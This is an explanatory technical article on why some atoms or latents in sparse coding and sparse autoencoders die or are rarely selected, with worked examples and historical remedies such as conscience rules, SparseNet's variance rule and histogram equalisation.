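# Dead and rarely selected units in sparse coding, and homeostatic gain control as a remedy

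## Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and what counts as a dead unit

Sparse coding describes data as a sum of a few standard pieces. Each piece, called an atom, is a vector of the same length as the input, and the whole learned set of atoms is called a dictionary. A small patch of a photograph might need ten edge-shaped atoms out of several hundred. The field began to grow quickly in the mid-1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned atoms from natural images and found that they resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. *Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit* (2016) traces the later methods to this result. In the 2020s a simpler related method, the sparse autoencoder, became a common tool for decomposing the internal activity of language models.

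In both methods, an atom changes only when it is selected, and some atoms are almost never selected, starting early in training. These atoms take up memory and computation but describe almost none of the data. Researchers who model the visual cortex encountered this problem early, and one of their solutions was homeostasis, a slow feedback rule that keeps a unit's activity near a set level.

### The linear model, coding and learning

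The model behind sparse coding is linear. An input $x$ is a weighted sum of atoms $d_1, \dots, d_N$ plus noise:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i d_i + \text{noise}$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is the amount of atom $i$ in this input, and most coefficients are zero. *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* (Perrinet, 2010) uses a dictionary of 324 atoms and image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so $x$ has 256 entries. Because there are more atoms than dimensions, many different sets of coefficients rebuild the same patch equally well, and the preference for few non-zero coefficients picks one of them. Finding the best few atoms is a hard search problem because there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten atoms from 324.

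Training alternates between a coding step, which holds the atoms fixed and chooses a few coefficients for an input, and a learning step, which holds those coefficients fixed and adjusts the atoms.

A popular shortcut for the coding step is matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993. As IEEE's *Matching pursuit algorithms* explains, the method is greedy, meaning it chooses one atom at a time without searching for the best combination. With atoms of length 1, it works as follows.

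1. Set the residual (the part of the input still unexplained) equal to $x$.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom. This is the atom's match score.
3. Pick the atom with the largest score, and use the score as its coefficient.
4. Subtract the coefficient times the atom from the residual.
5. Go back to step 2 until $k$ atoms are in use or the residual is small enough.

Suppose there are three atoms in two dimensions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the input (2, 4) is coded with a limit of two atoms. The match scores are 2 for A, 4 for B and 4.4 for C, so C is selected first. Subtracting 4.4 times C leaves (−0.64, 0.48), and the scores become −0.64 for A, 0.48 for B and zero for C. If scores are compared by absolute value, as Perrinet does, A is selected second and the final residual is (0, 0.48). B is never selected, although its first score was close to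 C's, because subtracting C's contribution removed most of the input's component along B.

The variants differ on whether an atom can be selected more than once for the same input. Perrinet allows each atom to be selected only once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) allow repeated selection and add up the atom's coefficients in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known answers.

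The learning step then moves each atom a little towards the error that remains:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \eta\, a_i \Big(x - \sum_j a_j d_j\Big), \qquad d_i \leftarrow \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The second operation, renormalisation, restores the atom to length 1, since otherwise an atom could raise its match scores just by growing longer. In the example, with $\eta$ = 0.01, C moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.590, 0.807), slightly closer to the direction of the input. B does not move, because the update is multiplied by the atom's coefficient, which is zero for B. Atoms begin to starve in this way, since C will match the next similar input slightly better than before and B will not.

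There is another way to get few coefficients, which is to solve for all of them at once and charge for their total size. The coding step then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It pulls every non-zero coefficient towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. For an atom at right angles to all the others, a match score above $\lambda$ loses $\lambda$, and a score between zero and $\lambda$ becomes exactly zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a score of 3 gives a coefficient of 2.5, and a score of 0.4 gives a coefficient of zero. The penalty therefore produces sparsity, but it also makes every surviving coefficient too small.

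### From image patches to network activations

Interpretability researchers apply the same linear model to a neural network's activations, the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or word fragment). Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons and represents each one as a direction in activation space rather than with its own neuron. If only a few features are present at a time, the activation vector is a sparse sum of these directions, and a dictionary might recover them. Researchers hope that each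 atom will stand for one recognisable concept.

Bricken and colleagues tried classic dictionary-learning methods but chose the sparse autoencoder, a weaker method, because it could handle their 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot access. Their dictionaries for a 512-neuron layer ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries.

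A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The hidden units are called latents. The encoder subtracts a learned centre, $b_{\text{dec}}$, from the input. It then computes each latent's pre-activation by taking the inner product of the result with that latent's encoder vector and adding the latent's bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$. The sparsity step $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the input by adding up the decoder vectors of the remaining latents. These decoder vectors, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, are the atoms.

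A sparse autoencoder replaces the iterative pursuit with one matrix multiplication. It doesn't subtract the winning latent's contribution before scoring the next, so two similar latents can both respond to the same part of the input. Training partly compensates for this. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had nearly the same decoder vector, their encoder vectors pointed further apart than their decoder vectors did, which helps the encoder distinguish them.

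Sparse autoencoders differ mainly in their activation function $\sigma$. The original choice was ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many small positive values remain, so the training loss adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a heavy penalty discards information, while a light one leaves codes too dense to interpret. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no L1 penalty, so the activations it keeps do not shrink.

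TopK gives every input the same number of latents, whether the input is simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch has two inputs, the first with pre-activations 9, 7, 6 and 1 and the second with 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 3, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one. After training there may be no batch to compare against, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead.

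JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), uses thresholds from the start. A latent is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and it then keeps its full value. The loss penalizes the number of active latents rather than their size. This count has no useful gradient, so the method uses an approximate one when a pre-activation falls within a small window around the threshold.

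Under all four steps, a latent that outputs zero on an input learns little or nothing from it. Atoms begin to die for the same reason, though the details differ.

### Dead, rare and almost always active

The selection frequency $p_i$ of a unit (an atom or a latent) is the share of inputs for which its coefficient is nonzero. Bricken and colleagues call it feature density. If exactly $k$ of $N$ units are active on every input, the frequencies add up to $k$, so their average is $k/N$ regardless of how selection is distributed among the units. With 32 active units out of 32,000, the average unit is active on one input in a thousand. This average is the natural target frequency $p_0$ for any rule designed to equalize selection frequencies.

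In practice, the frequencies at which latents activate span many orders of magnitude. In one run, Bricken and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution, one around 10⁻⁵ and another around 10⁻⁷. Human readers could interpret almost all the latents in the more frequent group but almost none in the rarer one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the rarer group, which they called the "ultralow density cluster", was an artifact of training and not something in the language model. Longer training eliminated more of these latents.

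These latents are not strictly dead, since a dead unit is one that never fires during a stated counting window. A count of dead units can therefore miss many that almost never fire. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work and whose comment appears alongside it, found no dead latents in his own autoencoder, but more than half of its latents had firing frequencies below 10⁻⁴. Judging by their encoder weights, nearly all of those were copies of the same latent.

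Dense latents are at the opposite extreme from dead units and fire on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies functions for many of them, such as tracking how far a token is from the start of its sentence, so they are not necessarily training faults. The term "dead" is also used inconsistently. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies it to a case where a small set of features fires on every example, which is the overused side of the same imbalance.

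Even with the standard meaning, the number of dead units depends on how long one waits for a unit to fire. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 training steps of 8,192 vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use 10,000 steps, which they put at 10 to 50 million tokens. They also record which latents stay silent within a single batch, but warn that this measure is noisy because it counts healthy but rarely firing latents as dead.

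If a unit fires with probability $p$ on each input, independently, it stays silent for $W$ inputs with probability $(1-p)^W$, or roughly $e^{-pW}$. The table gives this probability for the two humps that Bricken and colleagues found.

| Window | Inputs | Chance of a "dead" verdict at p = 10⁻⁵ | Chance of a "dead" verdict at p = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training batch | 8,192 | 92% | 99.9% |
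| Evaluation set of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million | under 0.01% | 90% |
| Window of Gao and colleagues | 10 million | practically 0% | 37% |
| Window of Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | practically 0% | under 0.01% |

A latent that fires on average once in ten million inputs is probably dead by one paper's standard and almost certainly alive by another's. Words cluster within documents, so firings are not independent, and the latent is somewhat more likely to go a whole window without firing than if they were. But the two papers' windows differ far too much in length for this to remove the disagreement.

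In *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found many dead latents when they trained BatchTopK autoencoders, and a nested variant called Matryoshka, to use few latents per input. Those latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the window used to count dead latents to register. Rare features can't explain this, because the researchers built the data themselves and set the rarest true feature to appear about once in 2,000 samples, or about 500 times in a million. A latent that misses all 500 is not tracking any single feature in the data, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

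The share of dead latents also depends on $k$, so it should be reported with $k$. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) counts a latent as dead if it never fires on the training corpus or the training queries. In dictionaries of 9,216 latents trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini, 29% were dead by this definition at $k$ = 64, 14% at $k$ = 128 and 4% at $k$ = 256.

### Summaries of uneven use

The line between dead and rare units is partly conventional, so it helps to measure the whole distribution of firing frequencies. Two measures are common, and both start from each unit's share of all firings, $q_i = p_i / \sum_j p_j$.

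Entropy is $H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, where a unit with no firings adds nothing. Its maximum is $\ln N$, when all shares are equal, so Chaudhry and colleagues divide by $\ln N$ to get a score between 0 and 1. The effective number of units is $e^H$. With four units at 25% each, $H$ is 1.39, the normalised score is 1 and the effective number is 4. With shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, $H$ falls to 0.80, the score to 0.58 and the effective number to about 2.2.

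The Gini coefficient is more familiar as a measure of income inequality. Sort the units from least to most used and plot the cumulative share of firings against the cumulative share of units. Equal use gives a 45-degree line, and the coefficient is twice the area between that line and the actual curve. For shares sorted in ascending order,

$$G = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\, q_{(i)} - \frac{N+1}{N}$$

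Four equally used units give $G$ = 0. The shares 0%, 10%, 20% and 70% give 2 × 3.6 / 4 − 1.25 = 0.55. If one unit accounted for all the use, $G$ would be 0.75, the maximum for four units. This maximum approaches 1 as the dictionary grows. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) recommends $G$ for measuring how sparse a single set of coefficients is, where a high value is good. Across the units of a dictionary, however, a high value means that a few units account for most of the use.

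A unit may fire rarely but strongly, so activation size is worth summarising as well as frequency. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at activation size in autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 latents. The ten most frequently firing latents carried a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If all latents were used equally, ten out of 4,000 would carry 0.25%.

Dead units still use memory and computation, because the encoder calculates every pre-activation before the sparsity step discards most of them. If 70% of a 32,000-unit dictionary is dead, 22,400 units are wasted and only about 9,600 are working. Similar or higher proportions of dead units have occurred in practice. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and they saw up to 90% dead in their own runs without countermeasures.

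The summary measures give very different scores for such a dictionary. If the 9,600 working units share the firings equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.70, which matches the dead share, and the effective number of units is 9,600. Normalised entropy is still 0.88, because logarithms grow so slowly that losing most of a large dictionary lowers the score only slightly. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies entropy to activation size and divides the effective number by the number of units still alive. If the working units also had equal total activation, that score would be 100% despite the dead units, so the dead count needs to be reported with it.

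## How competition and learning starve some atoms

At the start of training, atoms are usually random vectors, and none is systematically better suited to the data than another. The imbalance comes from a feedback loop between the coding step and the learning step. The coding step selects the atom that best matches an input, even by a tiny margin, and the learning step then turns that atom towards the input. That atom is then more likely to be selected for similar inputs, while the unselected atoms stay unchanged because their coefficients are zero.

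Repeated wins can open a large gap between an atom and its rivals. In 256 dimensions, a random atom typically has a match score of about 0.06 with an input of length 1. Suppose the same input keeps returning, one atom wins it every time, and the learning rate is 0.01. The tangent of the angle between that atom and the input then shrinks by about 1% per win. By a rough calculation, the atom's score passes 0.7 after about 280 wins, while a rival that has never won still scores about 0.06.

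The loop also occurs without greedy coding. In *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Perrinet (2019) compared matching pursuit with three other coding methods, two of which use the L1 penalty. With all four, some units learned faster early on, and the coding step then selected those units more often. In the worst case, a single unit learns and the coding step never selects the rest. Milder cases are common. In *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning*, Irofti (2016) reports that many atoms go unused during dictionary learning.

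### A two-atom example

In this example, two inputs of length 1 occur equally often, one pointing at 0 degrees and the other at 90 degrees. Atom 1 points at 45 degrees and atom 2 at −60 degrees. The coding step scores each atom by the cosine of the angle between the atom and the input, counts only positive scores, and chooses one atom per input.

| | Input at 0° | Input at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 (45°) | 0.707 | 0.707 |
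| Atom 2 (−60°) | 0.5 | −0.866 |

Atom 1 wins both inputs, so atom 2 never moves. The first input pulls atom 1 towards 0 degrees and the second pulls it equally hard towards 90, so if training averages the two updates, they cancel and atom 1 doesn't move either.

Turning atom 1 by hand would not reduce the error. At an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, it leaves a residual energy (the squared length of the unexplained part) of $\sin^2\varphi$ on the first input and $\cos^2\varphi$ on the second. The average is

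$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sin^2\varphi + \cos^2\varphi\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $\varphi$ is. Anything atom 1 gains on one input, it loses on the other. If the inputs arrive singly and in random order, atom 1 will wander a little, and with luck it might turn past 60 degrees, where its score on the first input drops below atom 2's 0.5. But the error gives it no push in that direction.

Now suppose that atom 2 wins the first input despite its lower score. The error rises at first, because atom 2 leaves a residual energy of 0.75 on that input, where atom 1 left 0.5. But atom 2 now has a non-zero coefficient, so it starts turning towards 0 degrees. Atom 1 now wins only the second input and turns towards 90 degrees. As the two atoms specialise, the error falls to zero.

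*Dictionary Learning with Equiprobable Matching Pursuit* points out that matching pursuit's selection rule is optimal for a fixed dictionary but not necessarily for learning one. When the dictionary is fixed, picking the best match is the right greedy step because no other single atom would remove as much of the residual. During learning, the same choice also decides which atom gets trained, and the best match can be the wrong one to train.

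Reconstruction error may not reveal the problem. Perrinet observed in his 2010 paper that some learned dictionaries seemed to represent images as efficiently as others even though they covered the range of possible edges unevenly.

Larger dictionaries can get stuck in a similar way. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, generated signals from a known dictionary of 48 atoms in 32 dimensions, using two atoms per signal, and tried to recover the dictionary from ten random starts. Four runs found 46 of the atoms and six runs found 44. The missing atoms always came in pairs. For each pair, one learned atom sat midway between the two missing ones, much as atom 1 sits between the two inputs, and another learned atom duplicated an atom already found. Schnass also sketched a proof that this arrangement is stable when the signals contain no noise, so longer training alone wouldn't repair it. The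 duplicate is wasted but still wins inputs, so a count of dead atoms would miss it.

### The same fault in competitive learning

Neural network researchers knew about this problem before the sparse coding work of the 1990s. In competitive learning, each unit has a weight vector $w_i$, the unit whose vector lies closest to the input wins, and only the winner learns:

$$w_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow w_{\text{winner}} + \eta\,(x - w_{\text{winner}})$$

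Vector quantisation, a method for compressing images and speech, stores a codebook of $N$ vectors and replaces each input with the nearest one. This is close to sparse coding with one atom per input and a coefficient fixed at 1. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the term "dead units" for units that start so far from every input that they may never update.

K-means clustering has a similar problem, called an empty cluster. The algorithm assigns every data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Suppose the points are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the centres are at 0.5, 10.5 and 30. The third centre gets no points, so it has no mean to move to. The total squared error stays at 1, although moving the third centre to 0 and the first to 1 would halve it.

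David Rumelhart and David Zipser proposed two remedies in 1985. They had trained competitive networks on images of letters that filled only part of the input grid, so a unit could start with most of its weight on grid positions that were never active. Their first remedy, leaky learning, also updates the losing units, but at a much lower rate than the winner (one-tenth in their experiments). In the two-atom example, a leak would slowly rotate atom 2 until it came within 45 degrees of the first input, and from then on it would win that input.

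DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, objected that the leak pulls every unit towards the average of all the inputs and tends to slow training. In the two-atom example, if the losing rate stays at a tenth of the winning rate, each atom settles about 6 degrees short of its own input, which leaves a residual energy of about 1%. That is small compared with 50%, though it would be larger with many units and many inputs pulling in other directions.

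Rumelhart and Zipser's other remedy gives each unit a threshold that rises when the unit wins and falls when it loses. DeSieno developed this idea in 1988 into a rule he called a conscience, because a unit that wins too often "begins to 'feel guilty'" and holds itself back. The rule keeps a running estimate $\hat p_i$ of how often unit $i$ is closest to the input, turns the shortfall from the target $p_0 = 1/N$ into a bias, and subtracts the bias from the unit's squared distance:

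$$\hat p_i \leftarrow \hat p_i + B\,(y_i - \hat p_i)$$

$$b_i = C\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - \hat p_i\right)$$

$$\text{winner} = \arg\min_i \left(\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - b_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is closest and 0 otherwise, $B$ sets how quickly the estimate changes, and $C$ sets the strength of the bias. The competition without the bias updates the frequencies, and the biased competition determines which unit learns. A unit that rarely wins therefore keeps its advantage until it can win its share without the bias, and then the advantage fades.

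DeSieno tested the rule with 15 units and $C$ = 10 on single numbers between 0 and 1, most of them near 0. A unit whose estimated win rate has fallen to zero then gets a bias of 10/15, or 0.67. The largest squared distance in that range is 1, so the unit can beat almost any other unit. A unit that wins 20% of the time gets a penalty of 1.33. All the units started at 0.5. With the conscience, they shared the inputs about equally after 3,200 inputs, whereas without it, at a learning rate of 0.03, they had still not spread out properly after 32,000.

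Another of his tests removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Under ordinary competitive learning, only one unit crossed the gap, and it won every input on the far side. If the rest of the distribution stayed as before, that side held about 69% of the inputs, and the other 14 units shared the remaining 31%. With the conscience, the units spread across both sides.

Ahalt, Krishnamurthy, Chen and Melton published a simpler rule in 1990, frequency-sensitive competitive learning. It multiplies each unit's distance by its number of wins $u_i$, which starts at 1:

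$$\text{winner} = \arg\min_i \; u_i\,\lVert x - w_i \rVert, \qquad u_{\text{winner}} \leftarrow u_{\text{winner}} + 1$$

A unit with a count of 100 at distance 0.1 scores 10, and a unit that has never won, at distance 5, scores 5 and takes the input. The correction is relative, so it weakens as the counts grow, and one more win matters much less to a unit with a count of ten thousand than to a unit with a count of two. It also cannot take an input away from a unit that sits exactly on it, because zero times any count is zero. The conscience can, because it adds a bias instead of multiplying.

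The evidence on how well the two rules work is mixed. Watkins and Tummala, in *Multiple Stage Vector Quantization Using Competitive Learning*, describe unit use under the frequency-sensitive rule as "remarkably even" and say that it converges faster than the conscience rule. But they also found that it needs excessive training when the codebook is large. Villmann and Claussen, in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas*, cite later analyses showing that the original frequency-sensitive rule does not reach equal use, and a finding that the conscience rule can be unstable. These reports are compatible if the frequency-sensitive rule gets close to equal use without reaching it, which would be enough to keep units alive.

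Equal use also doesn't quite minimise error. In theory, every vector in the best large codebook contributes the same total error, and a vector in a sparse region of the data can do that with fewer wins. Choy and Siu, in *Distortion Sensitive Competitive Learning for Vector Quantizer Design*, therefore changed the frequency-sensitive rule so that each win adds the winner's error to its count instead of 1. On a standard test photograph, the two rules performed almost equally with 32 codebook vectors, at 22.85 and 22.80 decibels (higher is better). With 1,024 vectors, the error-based rule reached 28.75 decibels and the win-counting rule 27.65.

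The conscience is still in use, for example in *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023). Sacouto and Wichert needed binary image codes with few active neurons, and found that sparsity on each input was not enough, because if every input activates the same small group of neurons, the others carry no information. They divided the neurons into groups, showed each group a different patch of the image, and ran a conscience within each group. For storing images in an associative memory, these codes worked better than those from deep autoencoders trained with a penalty on average firing rates, and almost as well as ideal random codes.

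### What makes starvation worse

Each atom learns more slowly in a larger dictionary. If ten atoms out of 324 are active per input and all get an equal share, each wins about once in 32 inputs, and the 280 wins in the earlier calculation take about 9,000 inputs. With 3,240 atoms and still ten active, they take about 91,000. Both figures assume equal shares, but in the larger dictionary the feedback loop has ten times as long to make the shares unequal. Perrinet (2019) reports that learning without homeostasis gradually got worse as the number of units grew.

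Stronger sparsity also starves atoms. In the two-atom example, the limit of one atom per input kept atom 2 from being selected. When each input can use two atoms, atom 2 recovers. Subtracting atom 1's contribution from the first input leaves (0.5, −0.5), which atom 2 matches with a score of 0.68, so atom 2 gets a non-zero coefficient and begins to learn. It also accounts for most of this remainder, which weakens the first input's pull on atom 1 and lets atom 1 turn towards the second input.

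*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes the same effect in a network that keeps only the $k$ largest hidden activations. With $k$ = 15 on images of handwritten digits, the network may tie individual hidden units to groups of training images in the first few passes through the data, much as k-means does. Later passes reinforce those units and leave the others "dead". The paper proposes starting at $k$ = 100, when every unit has a fair chance of being kept, and lowering $k$ steadily to 15 over the first half of training. Schnass likewise notes that recovery is most likely to fail when signals are very sparse and have little noise.

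Size and sparsity also compound each other's effects. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* tracked the share of live latents while training sparse autoencoders of several sizes. Dead latents took much longer to revive in autoencoders with a low $k$, especially those with many latents, and in some of the sparsest, some latents stayed dead. Training included an extra loss meant to revive dead latents, so size and sparsity alone would have a larger effect than these results show.

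The data can give some atoms an early advantage. Perrinet (2010) explains that the first atoms to learn tend to pick up the most salient features, such as strong edges, and that the coding step is then likely to select them again. The learning rule increases this advantage. Its update is the coefficient times the residual, and both double when the contrast of the input doubles, so a patch with twice the contrast moves its winning atom about four times as far. Faint features train their atoms slowly, and an atom that has learned a strong feature may also be selected for faint ones before any other atom has specialised in them.

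Which atoms starve also depends heavily on where they start. Had atom 2 begun at −40 degrees instead of −60, it would have scored 0.77 on the first input, beaten atom 1 and needed no correction. LBG, the standard batch algorithm for designing codebooks, named after Linde, Buzo and Gray, has the same weakness. Choy and Siu note that it easily gets stuck at a high error when the initial vectors are badly placed, and that the paper that introduced LBG also proposed a splitting method to deal with this. Splitting starts with a small codebook and divides vectors that are already in use, so new vectors begin near data.

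In 1987, Robert Hecht-Nielsen addressed the problem by moving the data instead of the units. As DeSieno describes the method, training starts by blending every input with the same constant vector, which brings the inputs close together. The constant vector's share of the blend then shrinks, and the units follow the inputs as they spread apart.

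## Gains set from the distribution of coefficients

SparseNet corrects the imbalance between units by using the variance of each atom's coefficients, rather than counting how often each unit wins as the conscience rule and its relatives do. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), the paper that launched sparse coding, used the algorithm to train 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. The atoms started out random, and during training the algorithm adjusted the length of each one "so as to maintain equal variance on each coefficient". *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) describes the model and its implications for neurobiology at greater length.

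### SparseNet's variance rule

The coding step in SparseNet minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the main run, $S(u)$ was $\log(1+u^2)$, and $\sigma$ was a constant shared by all atoms. Olshausen and Field also tried $|u|$, which gives the L1 penalty, and obtained similar atoms. They updated the atoms after every 100 patches, and the dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates.

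An atom's length matters in this cost. Doubling the length and halving the coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so without some control the atoms would keep growing. Renormalising every atom to length 1 is one way to stop them. SparseNet instead lets the lengths differ and ties each one to the atom's recent activity. With the atom's length as the quantity that changes, the rule that Perrinet gives in his 2019 paper is

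$$V_i \leftarrow (1-\eta_h)\,V_i + \eta_h \langle a_i^2 \rangle, \qquad \lVert d_i \rVert \leftarrow \lVert d_i \rVert \left(\frac{V_i}{V_{\text{goal}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\langle a_i^2 \rangle$ is the mean squared coefficient over the current batch, which serves as the variance because the coefficients average about zero. $V_i$ is a running estimate of this variance, and the target $V_{\text{goal}}$ is the same for every atom. The rate $\eta_h$ sets how quickly the estimate changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

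Suppose the goal is a variance of 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the coefficient of a rarely used atom has a variance of 0.05. The rule multiplies the atom's length by $0.5^{0.1}$, or 0.933. If the penalty is weak, the coefficient must grow in inverse proportion to rebuild the same part of an input, so its variance rises by about 15%, to 0.057. The atom keeps shrinking until the variance reaches the goal. An overused atom whose coefficient has a variance of 0.2 grows about 7% longer in one update, and its coefficient shrinks.

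The adjustment makes a rarely selected atom shorter. In his 2010 paper, Perrinet explains that the smaller norm gives the atom larger coefficients. The same penalty function applies to all atoms, so this atom becomes relatively more likely to take part in the code with a high value.

Simple arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. Take the L1 penalty in the form given earlier, with $\lambda$ = 0.5, and an atom at right angles to all the others. If the atom has length $\ell$ and the input's component along its direction is $s$, the coefficient is

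$$a = \frac{\ell s - \lambda}{\ell^2} \quad \text{when } \ell s > \lambda, \text{ and zero otherwise}$$

Shortening the atom from length 1 to 0.5 raises the coefficient from 2.5 to 4 for a strong match ($s = 3$), but lowers it from 0.3 to zero for a weak match ($s = 0.8$). This is because the shorter atom responds only to components above 1, instead of 0.5. The coefficient's variance can therefore increase even though the atom is selected less often.

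The shorter atom does learn faster from the inputs that still activate it. The learning step moves an atom in proportion to its coefficient, and the same movement turns a short atom through a larger angle. At $s$ = 3, the shortened atom turns about three times as fast for the same error. The log penalty has no sharp cut-off, but its pull toward zero weakens as coefficients grow, so strong matches again benefit most from the shortening. The rule looks best suited to atoms that have a few good matches and need to learn more from them, while an atom that matches every input weakly could fare worse.

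In the companion paper *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) divided each coefficient by its own standard deviation $\sigma_i$ inside the penalty, where the first paper used a common $\sigma$. The two costs agree when all the variances are equal. By equalising the variances, the rule therefore makes the common penalty depend on how large each coefficient is relative to the usual size for its atom.

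Most later algorithms keep only the renormalisation, as Perrinet observes. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) still rescales every atom to length 1 after each update. Fixing the lengths stops atoms from growing but does not even out their use. The replication notebook *Reproducing Olshausen's classical SparseNet (part 1)* (2017) reports that dictionaries with fixed lengths differed qualitatively from the originals, and attributes this to a lack of control over the competition. The notebook judges this by eye and does not measure selection frequencies.

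### Why equal variance is not enough

The variance rule has no effect on selection in matching pursuit, because Perrinet defines the match as the cosine of the angle between the atom and the residual, which doesn't depend on the atom's length. In the earlier three-atom example, the input (2, 4) has cosines of 0.45 with A, 0.89 with B and 0.98 with C. Halving B's length leaves its cosine at 0.89, so matching pursuit still selects C. B's coefficient would be twice as large if B were selected, but it never is, so its variance stays at zero and the rule keeps shrinking it.

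In versions of pursuit that compare raw inner products, an atom's length has the opposite effect from its effect in SparseNet. A shorter atom gets a lower score, so the overused atoms are the ones to shorten. *Reproducing Olshausen's classical SparseNet (part 4)*, a notebook from 2015, does this with 196 atoms and orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the chosen coefficients after each selection. It divides each atom's norm by its estimated variance. With fixed norms, some atoms remained close to noise and were unlikely to be selected. With the variance correction, the notebook reports that all atoms were selected about equally often. SparseNet's rule may therefore need its sign reversed when used with another coding method.

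Even where the rule works as intended, it equalises the wrong quantity for preventing starvation. Olshausen and Millman, in *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, found that coefficients did not follow the smooth distribution that the penalty implied. They tended to be in one of two states, either close to zero or active with a clearly non-zero value. If the inactive values are exactly zero, the variance splits into two factors:

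$$V_i = p_i\, m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the mean squared coefficient on the inputs that select atom $i$. An atom with coefficients of size 1 on 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.1. So does an atom with coefficients of size 10 on 0.1% of inputs. The variance rule treats the two atoms as equally used, although one wins a hundred times as often as the other.

Olshausen and Millman responded by changing the model of the coefficients. They gave each coefficient a narrow Gaussian for its inactive state and one or two wider Gaussians for its active states, and learned the probabilities of these states from the data together with the atoms. They trained 128 atoms on patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Their model can accurately describe a dictionary whose atoms are used unevenly, but it doesn't bring rarely used atoms back into use because it has no common target for how often atoms should be active.

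Perrinet also argues that a correction should use more than the variance of an atom's coefficients, because distributions with different shapes can have the same variance. An atom that wins often in the first iterations tends to develop a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than an atom that has learned less, and variance can miss this difference.

### Histogram equalisation

In 2010 Perrinet replaced the single number per atom with a whole curve, the gain function $z_i$. For any value $a$, the curve gives the share of past inputs on which atom $i$'s coefficient was at or below $a$:

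$$z_i(a) = P(a_i \le a)$$

Inputs that did not select the atom count as coefficients of zero. The coding step then chooses the atom whose match score $\bar a_i$ is highest by the standards of that atom's own history:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; z_i(\bar a_i)$$

Image-processing software uses the same transformation, histogram equalisation, to spread the brightness values of a photograph evenly over the available range. Perrinet calls matching pursuit with this selection rule Competition-Optimized Matching Pursuit (COMP).

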